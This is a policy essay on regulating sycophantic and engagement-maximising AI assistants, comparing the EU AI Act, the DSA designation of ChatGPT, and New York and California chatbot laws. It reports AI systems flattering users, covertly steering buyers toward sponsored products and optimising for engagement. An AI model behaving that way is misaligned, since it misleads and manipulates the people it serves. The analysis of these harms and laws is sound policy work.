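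Companies know their systems best, which is a good reason to let them choose the repair, but not to take their word that it worked. A company that defines the problem, picks the measure and reports the result is evaluating its own work. In 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's responses did not always match the behaviour it wanted, and it promised a five-step process, from defining the problem to measuring and reducing it. Georgetown Law (2025) replied that the announcement left parents and policymakers with more questions.

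The main argument against leaving redesign to companies is about incentives. Users rate flattering assistants more highly, so if only one company removes flattery, it may lose customers to its rivals. OpenAI, for example, brought back ChatGPT's intimate features, with stronger safeguards, after users objected to a colder version. Fraser and colleagues suspect that the safeguards partly serve to legitimise a design that maximises engagement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has denied that the company is "usage-maxxing".

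It is less clear how much business a company would lose. The experiments measured ratings and intentions, and people who say they would return to an assistant may not switch when it becomes blunter. For feeds, a loss of less than half a minute a day does not look ruinous. The argument about rivals therefore justifies a common rule better for chat assistants than for feeds, though the evidence is indirect even for chat assistants.

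The incentive problem is much clearer when the gap is a conflict of interest. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, persuasion nearly tripled the share of participants who chose a sponsored title, and most of them noticed nothing. An operator that earned commission on those sales would lose revenue by fixing the problem and would face few customer complaints if it didn't.

Fraser and colleagues describe the harms of companion chatbots as negative externalities, meaning that, like pollution, they fall on others whom the business does not compensate. The company keeps the profit from long, emotionally intense use, while users, families and public institutions bear the distress and isolation. This can happen without malice, and they think it justifies government intervention.

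The comparison fits some harms better than others. If flattery makes a user less willing to apologise to his sister, it also harms her, although she never chose the assistant. That is an externality in the strict sense. A user who follows flattering advice into a bad investment is a customer who could switch to another assistant. He probably stays because he mistakes flattery for objectivity, as many of Cheng and colleagues' participants did. Better information might correct that mistake, but telling the first user that his assistant flatters him helps his sister only if he also changes his behaviour.

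### How a rule can miss its purpose

Although the market has failed, a law might not do better, because laws also rely on measurable proxies and can go wrong in much the same way as rewards. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares a rule's purpose to the ideal specification of an AI system, its legal text to the design specification, and the text as courts and agencies apply it to the revealed specification. A rule is misspecified when its proxy fails to serve its purpose. It may be underinclusive, missing conduct it should cover, or overinclusive, covering conduct that does no harm.

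American controls on computer chips show how a company can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. In October 2022, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export advanced chips to China, because buyers there could use them to train powerful AI models. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the rule and sold the new versions in China as the A800 and H800, which were still very useful for training AI. The Department closed the gap with another rule in October 2023.

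A rule against flattery could fail just as easily. A law might cap how often an assistant may explicitly endorse what a user has done, which is roughly what Cheng and colleagues counted. A developer could comply by training its model to take no side, but many users would still feel vindicated because people often read neutral replies as approval.

Rules that are too broad cause a different problem. A 2011 Nevada law defined driverless cars so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to replace it. Ambrose expects similar trouble from bills against sycophancy, such as one in New York that would ban outputs that prioritise flattery. Users may disagree about whether "please" and "thank you" are polite or sycophantic.

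Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), by Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, distinguishes regulatory mismatch, where a rule fails to reduce the harm it addresses, from value conflict, where the rule damages some other goal. Even a perfectly drafted rule can create a value conflict. For example, Ambrose reports that the CHATBOT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would collect logs of children's conversations. Parents could then spot a dangerous attachment, but they could also read questions about sexuality that a teenager had asked a chatbot because asking at home felt unsafe.

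Guha and colleagues examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and concluded that each could fail because technical methods or government capacity were lacking. They would start by improving what the government knows, through reports of harmful incidents and outside audits under government oversight. This advice is sound when nobody outside the company can identify the cause of a fault. But it is a weaker reason to delay action on covert sponsored persuasion, because experiments have already shown the effect and the operator could stop it by deleting an instruction.

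*The Governance Misspecification Problem* suggests that legislators use fewer proxies, state each rule's purpose in its text so that courts interpret it accordingly, and require regular reviews of whether the rule still works. None of these is certain to work. There is little evidence on whether purpose clauses help, and agencies often treat reviews as a formality. Proxies also have advantages. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more easily than an instruction to drive safely.

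### Targeted safeguards or a general duty

The dispute over chatbots is largely about which of those two kinds of traffic rule to copy. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, favours specific measures for children: parental controls, labels on paid content, referral to crisis services when a child shows signs of suicidal thinking, and industry standards. Ambrose opposes regulating sycophancy as such because the term is hard to define, assistants differ, and Anthropic's research found that only 9 per cent of its chatbot's answers were sycophantic. Some services already let users choose how blunt or playful the assistant should be, and parents could make that choice for their children.

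The worry about definitions is serious. Presenting the same dispute to an assistant from both sides avoids the problem for disputes, but not for praise of a poem. Ambrose's appeal to users' preferences is less convincing. Ambrose correctly cites Cheng and colleagues' study as proof that people prefer flattering models even when the advice is bad, but that preference is a reason to doubt that competition will solve the problem. Ambrose also argues that many Facebook and Instagram users preferred the algorithmic feed when Meta offered a chronological one, but the Twitter studies found that what people use can differ from what they say they want.

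Ambrose's case for transparency is weak when applied to advertising. Ambrose considers warning labels mostly ineffective because users click past them, yet would rely on labels for paid content. In the book-buying experiment, a warning and "Sponsored" labels gave buyers no significant protection. Labels do help investigators find sponsored content, which is still a reason to require them.

Fraser and colleagues compared Australia's online safety code, the chatbot laws of New York and California, and OpenAI's own measures, and found all of them too narrow. Dependence can develop over hundreds of conversations without any sentence that a content rule would forbid. They therefore propose a general duty of care that would require companies that provide companion chatbots to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in users' best interests. Specific rules would remain, but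 following them would not by itself prove that a company had met its duty.

They agree with Ambrose that reminders such as "you are talking to a chatbot" achieve little, but for a different reason: users generally know this already and become attached anyway. Fraser and colleagues would keep the reminders because they are easy to add and may help some people.

To combine rules with companies' expertise, Fraser and colleagues recommend the Australian approach, in which industry drafts a code and a public regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, approves and enforces it. This gives engineers a say in what is practicable without making compliance voluntary. It also brings the regulator close to the companies, which Fraser and colleagues acknowledge could increase the risk of regulatory capture. They disclose that one of them holds an honorary advisory post with the Commissioner.

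Critics of a general duty complain that it is vague. Ambrose predicts expensive lawsuits and expects nervous companies to block helpful conversations about eating disorders or sexuality. *Can we rely on law*, an essay on legal standards, points out that an open standard deters people from inventing loopholes but gives little guidance to those who want to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* answers part of this criticism by arguing that courts would ask what a reasonable company would have done in the same situation, so they would be unlikely to hold a start-up to the same standard as a large company. A duty on every company would also put competitors under the same rule, which matters if flattery attracts customers.

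A general duty may soon turn into specific rules. Fraser and colleagues point out that Britain first planned a broad duty of care for online platforms, but companies demanded certainty, and the duty became a set of fairly specific rules that now protect a company from liability if it follows them. Fraser and colleagues do not explain in detail how to prevent the same change in a duty covering chatbots, and they leave a full theory of the duty to later work.

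Others go further than either camp. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* opposes regulating AI companions as lightly as America usually regulates information technology. Fair Observer's *Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms* (2026) accepts safe design as the right goal but argues that companies will not change their business models without strong privacy law and large civil penalties. This argument is reasonable for companies that profit from a harm, but weaker when the harm comes from an honest mistake in a reward, which the company would rather correct.

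Much of the disagreement comes from treating different gaps as one problem. Specific safeguards suit harms that a regulator can describe in advance, such as undisclosed advertising. A general duty suits conflicts of interest that keep changing, because a company that profits from users' dependence can find new ways to encourage it faster than a legislature can forbid the old ones. Neither is much use against misgeneralisation, because the company's aim and reward are already right.

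### Matching the instrument to the gap

The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) advises policymakers to identify as precisely as they can the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For a misspecified assistant, it also helps to ask whether anyone knows a fix and who gains from delay. If the company knows the fix, regulators mostly need to check on it when it loses by delay, but they need to order the fix when it profits from delay. If nobody knows a reliable fix, a law prescribing a design would only force companies to adopt a guess, so it is better to require tests and reports, and to restrict the most dangerous uses in the meantime.

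The table applies these questions to the gaps that an investigator is likely to find. The duty suggested in the row on engagement has to cover competitors too, because a company that acts alone may lose users. The row on licensed models reflects the position of the tutoring company, which is responsible for an assistant whose training it cannot change.

| Type of gap | Is a fix known? | Who gains from delay? | Suggested instrument |
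|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified reward, such as one built on thumbs-up clicks | Partly: change or reweight the reward, or restore the earlier model | The operator, briefly, while approval ratings rise | Let the company choose the repair; require tests and evidence that it worked |
| Misspecification inherited from a licensed model | Often, but only the developer can apply it | The developer, which avoids the cost of retraining | Require the developer to share information and help with the repair |
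| Conflict of interest: covert promotion of sponsored products | Yes: remove the instruction to persuade | The operator and its advertisers | Prohibit the practice; add labels to help detection |
| Conflict of interest: flattery or dependence that increases engagement | Partly: prompts and product limits, at some cost in warmth | The operator, and any rival that keeps the feature | A duty of care on all competitors, with protective defaults for minors |
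| Misgeneralisation | Not reliably: more varied training may help | Nobody directly, though the developer saves money | Varied tests and incident reports; restrict high-risk uses until results improve |
| Cause still unknown | No | Whoever holds the records | Order disclosure of the records first, with temporary limits if the harm is serious |

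## Deciding which assistants a rule covers and how strictly

Whichever instrument legislators choose, they have to specify which assistants it covers. A duty of care for companion chatbots has no effect until someone defines the term. Legislators also have to decide how strict the rule should be for each kind of assistant, because a tutoring company might not be able to afford tests that OpenAI could easily pay for. Laws deal with both problems by sorting systems into risk tiers, legal classes that each carry their own duties.

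Existing laws classify assistants by their purpose, their model's capabilities, who uses them, or how many people use them. None of these criteria describes an assistant's objective. OpenAI's April 2025 update changed GPT-4o's rewards and made it flatter people, but ChatGPT's uses, audience and number of users stayed the same and its capabilities nearly so, so any of these criteria would have put both versions in the same tier. Tiers can still be useful, because they only have to place the right companies under a duty, and the duty can then address the objective. But an assistant with a badly misspecified objective could fall outside every tier.

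### Four ways to sort assistants

A law that sorts by use puts heavier duties on systems built for certain listed jobs, such as marking exams or assessing loan applications. This works well for a system with one job, but a general assistant has thousands, and a reward that favours agreement can affect its advice in all of them. Sorting by use also puts assistants with the same fault under different rules. If the tutoring company and a meditation app license the same flattering model, perhaps only the tutoring company has a listed use, although the same reward shaped both products.

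Legislators who sort assistants by capability usually go by the computing power used in training, because they can't measure capability directly. This makes sense for dangers that only a powerful model can pose, such as help with sophisticated cyberattacks. But small models can flatter users too, and Bohacek and colleagues were trying to remove flattery from one that could run on a laptop. Measuring computing power also misses anything the operator adds to the model. In the book-buying experiment by Salvi and colleagues, the problem came from an instruction that any operator could have written.

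Most of the new American chatbot laws define their scope by audience and protect minors. Children probably have less experience to help them judge an assistant's praise, and legislators find it easier to agree on protecting them. But a law limited to minors would not have protected the buyers whom the assistant steered towards sponsored books, because they were adults. Such a law also burdens adults, because an operator can't identify children without checking adults' ages too.

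Size is a useful criterion because a slight bias in a very large service can do more total damage than a severe one in a small service. Suppose that a flattering update leads one user in a thousand to act on bad advice. In a service with 159 million users, that is 159,000 people. A companion app with 500,000 users would have to mislead almost a third of them to affect as many people. The small app could still be far more dangerous for each user, and a law based on size would not cover it until it grew.

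A legislature could instead classify assistants by their objective, with heavier duties for any operator that trains or ranks its assistant on users' reactions or earns commission on its recommendations. This would target misspecification more directly, but the regulator would need the company's internal records to find out whether the heavier duties applied. A company might also avoid those duties by replacing thumbs-up clicks with predicted satisfaction, even if its assistant stayed much the same. It seems better to decide coverage by features that outsiders can see, and to address the objective in the duties that covered operators must meet.

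### Where an ordinary assistant lands in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI mainly by use and separately by capability. The dates below reflect the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment that postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

| Part of the Act | What triggers it | Applies from | An ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited manipulation (Article 5) | Manipulative or deceptive techniques that are likely to cause significant harm | 2 February 2025 | Outside, unless it manipulates users to this degree |
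| High-risk uses | An intended purpose on the Act's list, or a role in the safety of a regulated product | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products | Outside, unless the company offers it for a listed use |
| Transparency (Article 50) | Direct interaction with people | 2 August 2026 | Inside |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Very large amounts of training computation, or designation by the Commission | 2 August 2025 | Inside only through its model, and the duties fall on the developer |

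Article 5 bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must impair their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The distortion need only be an effect of the system, and under the Act's preamble the company need not have intended the harm. An operator therefore can't avoid liability simply by showing that a reward went wrong by accident, although it could argue that the resulting manipulation was not "purposeful".

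Significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The assistant that secretly promoted sponsored books fits the description of manipulation quite well, but at worst its buyers ended up with a book they liked less than another they could have chosen. The same technique might meet the condition if it were used to sell pensions or loans. Ordinary flattery is even less likely to be banned, because a single reply rarely does much damage and any harm tends to build up over many conversations.

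The Act's list of high-risk uses includes education, employment, credit and elections. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines by the company's own instructions, sales material and technical documents. If the tutoring company offered its assistant for evaluating what pupils had learned, and a school used it that way, the assistant would be high-risk. It probably would not be if the company offered it to parents for practice at home.

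A test based on declared purpose cannot catch an objective that has political effects nobody intended. In elections, a system is high-risk if a company intends it to influence votes. That leaves out a feed that ranks by engagement, because nobody built it for that purpose, even though Stray and colleagues found that the choice of ranking slightly changes political attitudes.

Most ordinary assistants therefore fall under Article 50. The company must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. An operator that publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must also disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person reviews the text and someone takes editorial responsibility. Neither duty addresses objective misspecification. Fraser and colleagues also pointed out that users of companion chatbots generally already know they are talking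 to a machine.

The capability tier concerns the model underneath. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do a wide range of tasks, poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do. A common rule of thumb gives the number of operations:

operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of text fragments in training

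Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text would take about 7 × 10²³ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. Training one with 405 billion parameters on the same text would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and may consider the number of users when it does.

Developers in this tier must evaluate their models and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice for these duties lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, so the tier could cover a reward that teaches a large model to manipulate people. It seems less likely to cover everyday flattery, and it does not cover a ranking score that a separate operator has added. A companion app that runs on a small model could fall outside the tier.

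### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The strictest tier of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers search engines and online platforms, such as social networks, that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. It was the first generative AI service to enter this tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function.

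ChatGPT did not clearly fit the DSA's definition of a search engine, which is a service that lets users search, in principle, all websites. An ordinary search engine returns a list of links, while ChatGPT composes an answer. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), written before the designation, argued that the law should look at function and include services that synthesise answers. The Commission reached the same result. In a statement quoted by Business Standard, it called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The law firm commentary in Mondaq concludes that a service's function now matters more than its owner's label for it, and that other assistants with live search will probably attract similar attention.

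The designation clearly covers search, but how far it covers the rest of ChatGPT is disputed. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that only some ChatGPT users use search and that the chat interface does not necessarily search the web. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. However, the DSA also requires a designated company to assess risks from "related systems", and they think there is a case that chat is one. They had explored ways to designate ChatGPT three years earlier, so they are not neutral. The Commission has claimed the power to investigate related systems "where applicable", which does not settle whether chat is one.

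This dispute matters because sycophancy occurs mostly in chat. Someone who asks whether to apologise to his sister does not need a web search, so if chat falls outside the designation, OpenAI may not have to assess how ChatGPT answers him. Even under a narrow reading, the assessment might still have to cover the rewards. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that a model's design and use, from its training data to the ranking of its output, affect the information users receive. If the same model writes the search summaries, a reward that favours agreement could easily slant those too.

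The designation should help more directly with conflicts of interest. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI announced that advertisers across Europe would be able to place ads in ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the company must now examine the risks of its advertising as well as those of search, and keep a public repository of the ads.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification before these duties begin, "i.e. by January 2027". News reports give different dates. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) and Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* both give the end of November, although Politis also mentions a period of four months. CyberInsider gives the end of December. Four months from 31 August runs to the end of December, so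 January is consistent with the rule but November is not.

Duties tied to size tiers take effect slowly. According to Verfassungsblog, OpenAI had disclosed 120.4 million search users by October 2025, so about 15 months will have passed between that disclosure and the start of the duties. The flattering version of GPT-4o was available for about five days. To enter the tier, a service must also fit one of the DSA's categories. Reddit and Roblox entered it as platforms where users share content with the public, Roblox with only about 46.6 million users. A companion app that neither searches the web nor lets users publish anything has no obvious category, however many users it has.

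### What American states count as a companion

California and New York focus on children, but each first has to define which chatbots its rules cover, and their definitions differ widely.

California's definition of a companion chatbot, as summarised in the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and are capable of meeting a user's social needs. The test includes having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several interactions. The word "capable" makes the definition broader than "companion" suggests, because some users will treat even an assistant sold for writing emails as a friend if it remembers them and chats warmly.

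Governor Gavin Newsom signed a new law for these chatbots, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone most of the protections meant for children. Most of the remaining duties apply only to operators that admit children. The National Law Review reports that operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need not submit or publish summaries of their audits before 2032.

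New York's older law, already in effect, covers AI companions that simulate a sustained human relationship. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* lists the signs as remembering past interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up conversations about personal matters. The state's newer law is far broader. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

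The newer law, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers any generative AI system with a natural language interface that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", even if it has no memory, warmth or simulated relationship. ChatGPT easily fits this definition, and Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) names it as an example. The law's banned features include flattery, so a regulator could act against sycophancy in ordinary assistants.

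The age rule extends that reach further by letting an operator offer the banned features only to a user who is not a known minor and whose age it has checked by a permitted method. An operator that never checks therefore cannot defend itself by saying it did not know a user was a minor. Until the attorney general's detailed rules arrive, a user's statement about their age counts only if they say they are a minor, so an adult who refuses the check should get the version meant for children. California's option of protecting everyone could have the same effect, so a rule aimed at minors may also reduce flattery for many adults.

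Business groups object to the scope of New York's law. The Business Council of New York State argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential online tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Tech:NYC, which represents the state's technology industry, criticised its "vague language". Both groups speak for companies that the law will bind, but Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that works on data protection and AI governance, shares part of their concern. In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Gluck asked where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

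A wide definition of covered assistants seems right if the aim is to reduce sycophancy, since a homework assistant can flatter a child as easily as a companion app can. It becomes a problem when the rule's duties are vague, because many more companies then have to guess what those duties require.

New York's newer law probably covers the tutoring company's homework assistant, because the assistant gives pupils ongoing, adaptive answers and tutoring is not obviously one of the exempt purposes. The law defines the operator as whoever provides the system to the user, so the tutoring company must answer for flattery that the licensed model learned elsewhere. In California, an assistant that forms no relationship with pupils is probably not a companion chatbot. If it were one, the state's education exclusion would not exempt it, because that exclusion covers only colleges and other postsecondary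 institutions.

### What the exemptions let through

Both states exempt customer service, but on different terms. In New York the exemption holds only if the bot is "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Suppose a shoe retailer builds its bot on a general language model, with a system prompt that tells it to discuss only orders and shoes. If a teenager can still get it to talk about his parents' divorce, the bot fails that test and the retailer could lose its exemption. New York's wording encourages companies to build narrow systems, but it also makes the exemption depend on how well a prompt keeps determined users on topic.

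California's statute exempts bots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. The statute, as excerpted in Sidley, also exempts certain video game characters and voice-controlled speakers. A game character is exempt only if it stays on the subject of the game and cannot discuss topics such as mental health or self-harm. A speaker is exempt only if it does not sustain a relationship across interactions or produce replies likely to stir the user's emotions.

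Exempting customer service bots from chatbot rules, as both states do, makes sense if the danger is emotional dependence, since few people become attached to such bots. It makes less sense if the danger is sponsored persuasion, because a retailer has more reason than most operators to steer customers towards whatever earns it the highest margin. General consumer protection law still prohibits retailers from deceiving customers, but it does not require them to examine what their bots optimise for.

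Feeds need separate laws because scrolling through posts isn't a conversation. California's AB 1709 will require social media platforms to offer children under 16 a version without algorithmically personalised feeds, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. That removes one misspecified objective without requiring proof that it is misspecified. However, a news company that summarises articles for its readers may not count as a social media platform, even if it ranks those articles by predicted clicks.

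### Whether federal law will override the states

Pre-emption is when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress has done little to regulate AI, as Boston 25 News reported when Hochul signed New York's law, although President Trump has warned states not to regulate it themselves. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law to pre-empt them. Neither the warning nor the order can repeal state law, and the order excluded child-safety laws from the pre-emption it proposed.

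That exclusion gives states a reason to sort assistants by audience, even though users' age isn't evidence about an assistant's objective. If Congress adopted the same exception, a ban on flattering minors would have a good chance of surviving, while a general duty to reduce sycophancy toward adults might not.

Lawsuits may be the more immediate threat. Industry groups have already sued California and other states over online safety laws, arguing that a state cannot gain the right to regulate speech by calling it addictive. New York's ban on flattery looks open to a similar challenge because it regulates what a chatbot may say, not just how the company collects data or designs its menus.

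### China and Australia

China's rules on human-like AI interaction services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and communication style and that interact with users emotionally. That definition clearly includes companion apps, but it excludes an assistant that answers tax questions in a neutral tone, even if the assistant always agrees with the user about what is deductible.

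The Chinese draft combined this definition with a size test, requiring a security assessment once a provider had a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The DSA's threshold is 450 times that monthly figure, so a companion app would reach the Chinese one much sooner. This combination deals with small but intense services better than the European tier does, provided the definition covers them.

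Australia's online safety code, whose provisions on companion chatbots took effect in March 2026, covers content an assistant might show children, such as sexual material or encouragement of self-harm. A company can check for such content fairly directly. But Fraser and colleagues' criticism of content rules applies, since a child can become dependent on an assistant without reading anything the code restricts. An operator could comply with the code and still train its assistant to maximise conversation length.

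### Four assistants under the same laws

The table classifies four assistants, assuming each is open to the public, including children, in the EU, New York and California. Most of these questions have not yet come before a court, so the entries are interpretations of the legal texts, not settled law.

| Assistant | EU AI Act | EU Digital Services Act | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
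| General assistant with search and memory | Disclosure that it is AI; extra duties on the developer if the model exceeds the computing threshold | Top tier if search reaches 45 million monthly users; chat disputed | Inside the newer law; possibly inside the older one, depending on how it converses | Probably a companion chatbot, because memory helps it sustain a relationship |
| Companion app | Disclosure; a ban if it manipulates users and significant harm is likely | Probably outside the top tier, unless it adds search or public sharing and grows very large | Inside both laws | Inside |
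| Retailer's service bot | Disclosure | Outside on its own; possibly a related system if it belongs to a very large marketplace | Exempt only if it cannot answer on other topics | Exempt if the retailer uses it only for customer service |
| News-digest assistant | Disclosure if readers converse with it; labels on AI-written public-interest text without editorial control | Outside, unless it works as a search engine or platform and reaches 45 million users | Inside the newer law if readers can converse with it, unless a narrow research exemption applies | Probably outside, because it does not meet social needs |

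The general assistant is subject to the most rules, mainly because it does so many things. The companion app may well pose a greater risk to each user, yet EU law could require little more than a notice that the app is an AI.

The classifications also depend on features that an operator can add or remove without changing the objective. Suppose the news company ranks stories by predicted clicks and lets readers type follow-up questions about them. In New York, the assistant falls under the newer law only because of the text box. The company could remove the box so that the law no longer applied, and still rank stories by clicks.

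## Wording the obligation

A law that covers an assistant has to state what the company operating it must do. Drafters can regulate the assistant's output, for example by banning flattering replies. They can regulate its objective, by forbidding the company to optimise for engagement at the expense of safety. Or they can regulate the result, by requiring the company to avoid unreasonable harm.

| Wording | What the company must change | What the regulator must prove | Which gaps it reaches |
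|---|---|---|---|
| Output: no flattery | The replies, by retraining, a new system prompt or a filter | That a reply was flattering | Misspecification, conflicts of interest and misgeneralisation, whenever they show in replies |
| Objective: no optimising for engagement over safety | Rewards, ranking scores and internal targets | What the company optimised for, usually from its own records | Conflicts of interest, and misspecified rewards that measure engagement |
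| Result: no unreasonable harm | Whatever a careful company would have changed | Harm, its cause, and a lack of reasonable care | Conflicts of interest; the other two only if the company should have foreseen the harm |

An output rule needs the least evidence and applies whatever caused the flattery. But a company can comply by filtering replies without changing the reward that encouraged it. New York's newer chatbot law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, relies mainly on this kind of rule.

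### New York's ban on flattery

The New York State Senate's text of S9051B restricts twelve "unsafe AI companion features". Clause (d) covers features whose outputs "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", and the act defines neither term. The attorney general would not have to show that the flattery harmed anyone, that the operator intended it, or which reward produced it.

It is less clear whether one flattering reply is enough. The act applies to a "design feature" that produces such outputs "at any point" in an interaction. An operator could argue that a single flattering reply is an accident, not a design feature. The attorney general could answer that "at any point" would mean little if she had to prove a pattern.

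The first draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) covered only outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy with the user over the user's safety". The Senate dropped the reference to safety in the second draft and left it out of the final text, a change that matters most for ordinary praise.

| Reply to a minor | First draft | Final text |
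|---|---|---|
| Praise for a plan to stop taking prescribed medicine | Covered | Covered |
| "Good point", to a pupil who defends a wrong answer | Probably not covered, because nobody's safety is at stake | Covered |
| "That's a smart question", when it is one | Not covered | Unclear |

The last reply is an example from *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), which finds no direct answer in the statute. The first draft would have missed the tutoring company's fault almost entirely, while the final text covers it but may also cover deserved praise. Neither version mentions whether the praise is accurate, although accuracy is most of the difference between encouraging a pupil and flattering him.

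Citizen Portal's account of the Assembly debate describes sycophancy as "repeated, uncritical reinforcement", which would have been a better definition but is not in the act. The attorney general can still supply a better one, because the act lets her make rules to carry it out. She knows the bill well, since her office helped develop it, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that supported it. Until she defines the term, the complaint about vagueness seems fair.

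### Whether children lose their tutors

Business groups argue that unclear rules will lead companies to withdraw useful products. The Business Council's memo opposing the bill, *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, gives the example of an AI tutor saying "I think you did a great job on that answer." The council expects pupils from poorer families to lose most, because they use such tools in place of private tutors. Tech:NYC, quoted in Stieber's *New York Bans Artificial Intelligence Features For Children* (2026), says coding assistants and career platforms are also at risk.

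Some of the memo's complaints no longer apply. It criticizes a ban on the words "I", "my" and "me", which was in the first draft but not the final text. The act also bans certain features rather than tutors themselves, so a homework assistant that marks answers plainly can stay on the market.

The tutoring company may have bigger problems than flattery. Clause (b) bans outputs implying that the assistant has a professional relationship or an authority role with the user, and a tutor arguably has both. Clause (f) bans using "matters personal to the user" that the assistant learned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The act does not settle whether a pupil's mistakes in last week's fractions count as personal. If they do, the assistant cannot use them to plan this week's practice.

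Assemblyman Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly, replied that a company unable to make a chatbot safe for children should not offer it to them. The supporters' evidence mostly concerns more serious matters than praise. One case raised in the debate was that of a 16-year-old who, according to lawsuits, received instructions for self-harm from a chatbot. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on unsafe chatbot features for minors* (2026), a fact sheet for the bill, cites seven lawsuits against OpenAI under the heading "AI Delusional Disorder". Constant agreement could plausibly reinforce a delusion, so these cases have some bearing on clause (d). They are much better support for the clauses on self-harm and secrecy, which would still stand if clause (d) were removed.

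### A clause that names an objective

Clause (k) is the only duty in S9051B that mentions optimisation. It covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". The wording barely changed between drafts. The Business Council rightly calls it "vague and circular".

Companies optimise an assistant over many thousands of replies, so a single output cannot show what they were optimising for. For example, if a 15-year-old tells an assistant at one in the morning that she is going to bed and it asks about her day, the operator may have rewarded long sessions, or the model may have picked up the habit from ordinary human conversation. An attorney general who relies on the transcript is enforcing another rule about what an assistant says rather than what it was optimised for.

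She also has to identify a guardrail that the reply overrode. In this example, an operator that limits late-night conversations with minors could break clause (k), but one that never set such a limit could not, because there would be no limit for the reply to override. This gives companies a small reason to promise fewer safeguards. An operator could even train its assistant on session length and still comply, provided no reply overrode its guardrails.

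A rule about the assistant's objective itself would apply to the operator's decisions. It might read: "An operator must not train, tune or rank a covered assistant on session length, return visits or predictions of either." A regulator could then prove a violation from the reward and its weights, without finding a bad reply, and the operator would have to change the reward.

But this version would probably not have stopped the GPT-4o update of April 2025, because thumbs-up clicks measure approval, not time spent. Extending the ban to approval would cover much of the preference training that makes assistants useful. A narrower rule could allow approval as a reward but require the developer to check it against accuracy. The rule would also have to bind developers. S9051B's prohibition applies to operators, and the final text removed developers from its definition of a "responsible party".

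### How the age check sets the default

As Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law* explains, S9051B's restrictions apply until the company confirms that the user is an adult.

A universal age check is compatible with the act's "actual knowledge" standard, under which a user counts as a covered minor only if the operator knows their age. The Business Council argues that the two conflict, but they apply at different times. If a 16-year-old passes a check that estimates age from a face, the operator may treat her as an adult. If she later mentions that she is in tenth grade and the operator learns of it, the operator can no longer rely on the check. The check does burden adults, who must prove their age to get an assistant that offers an opinion or remembers their health problems.

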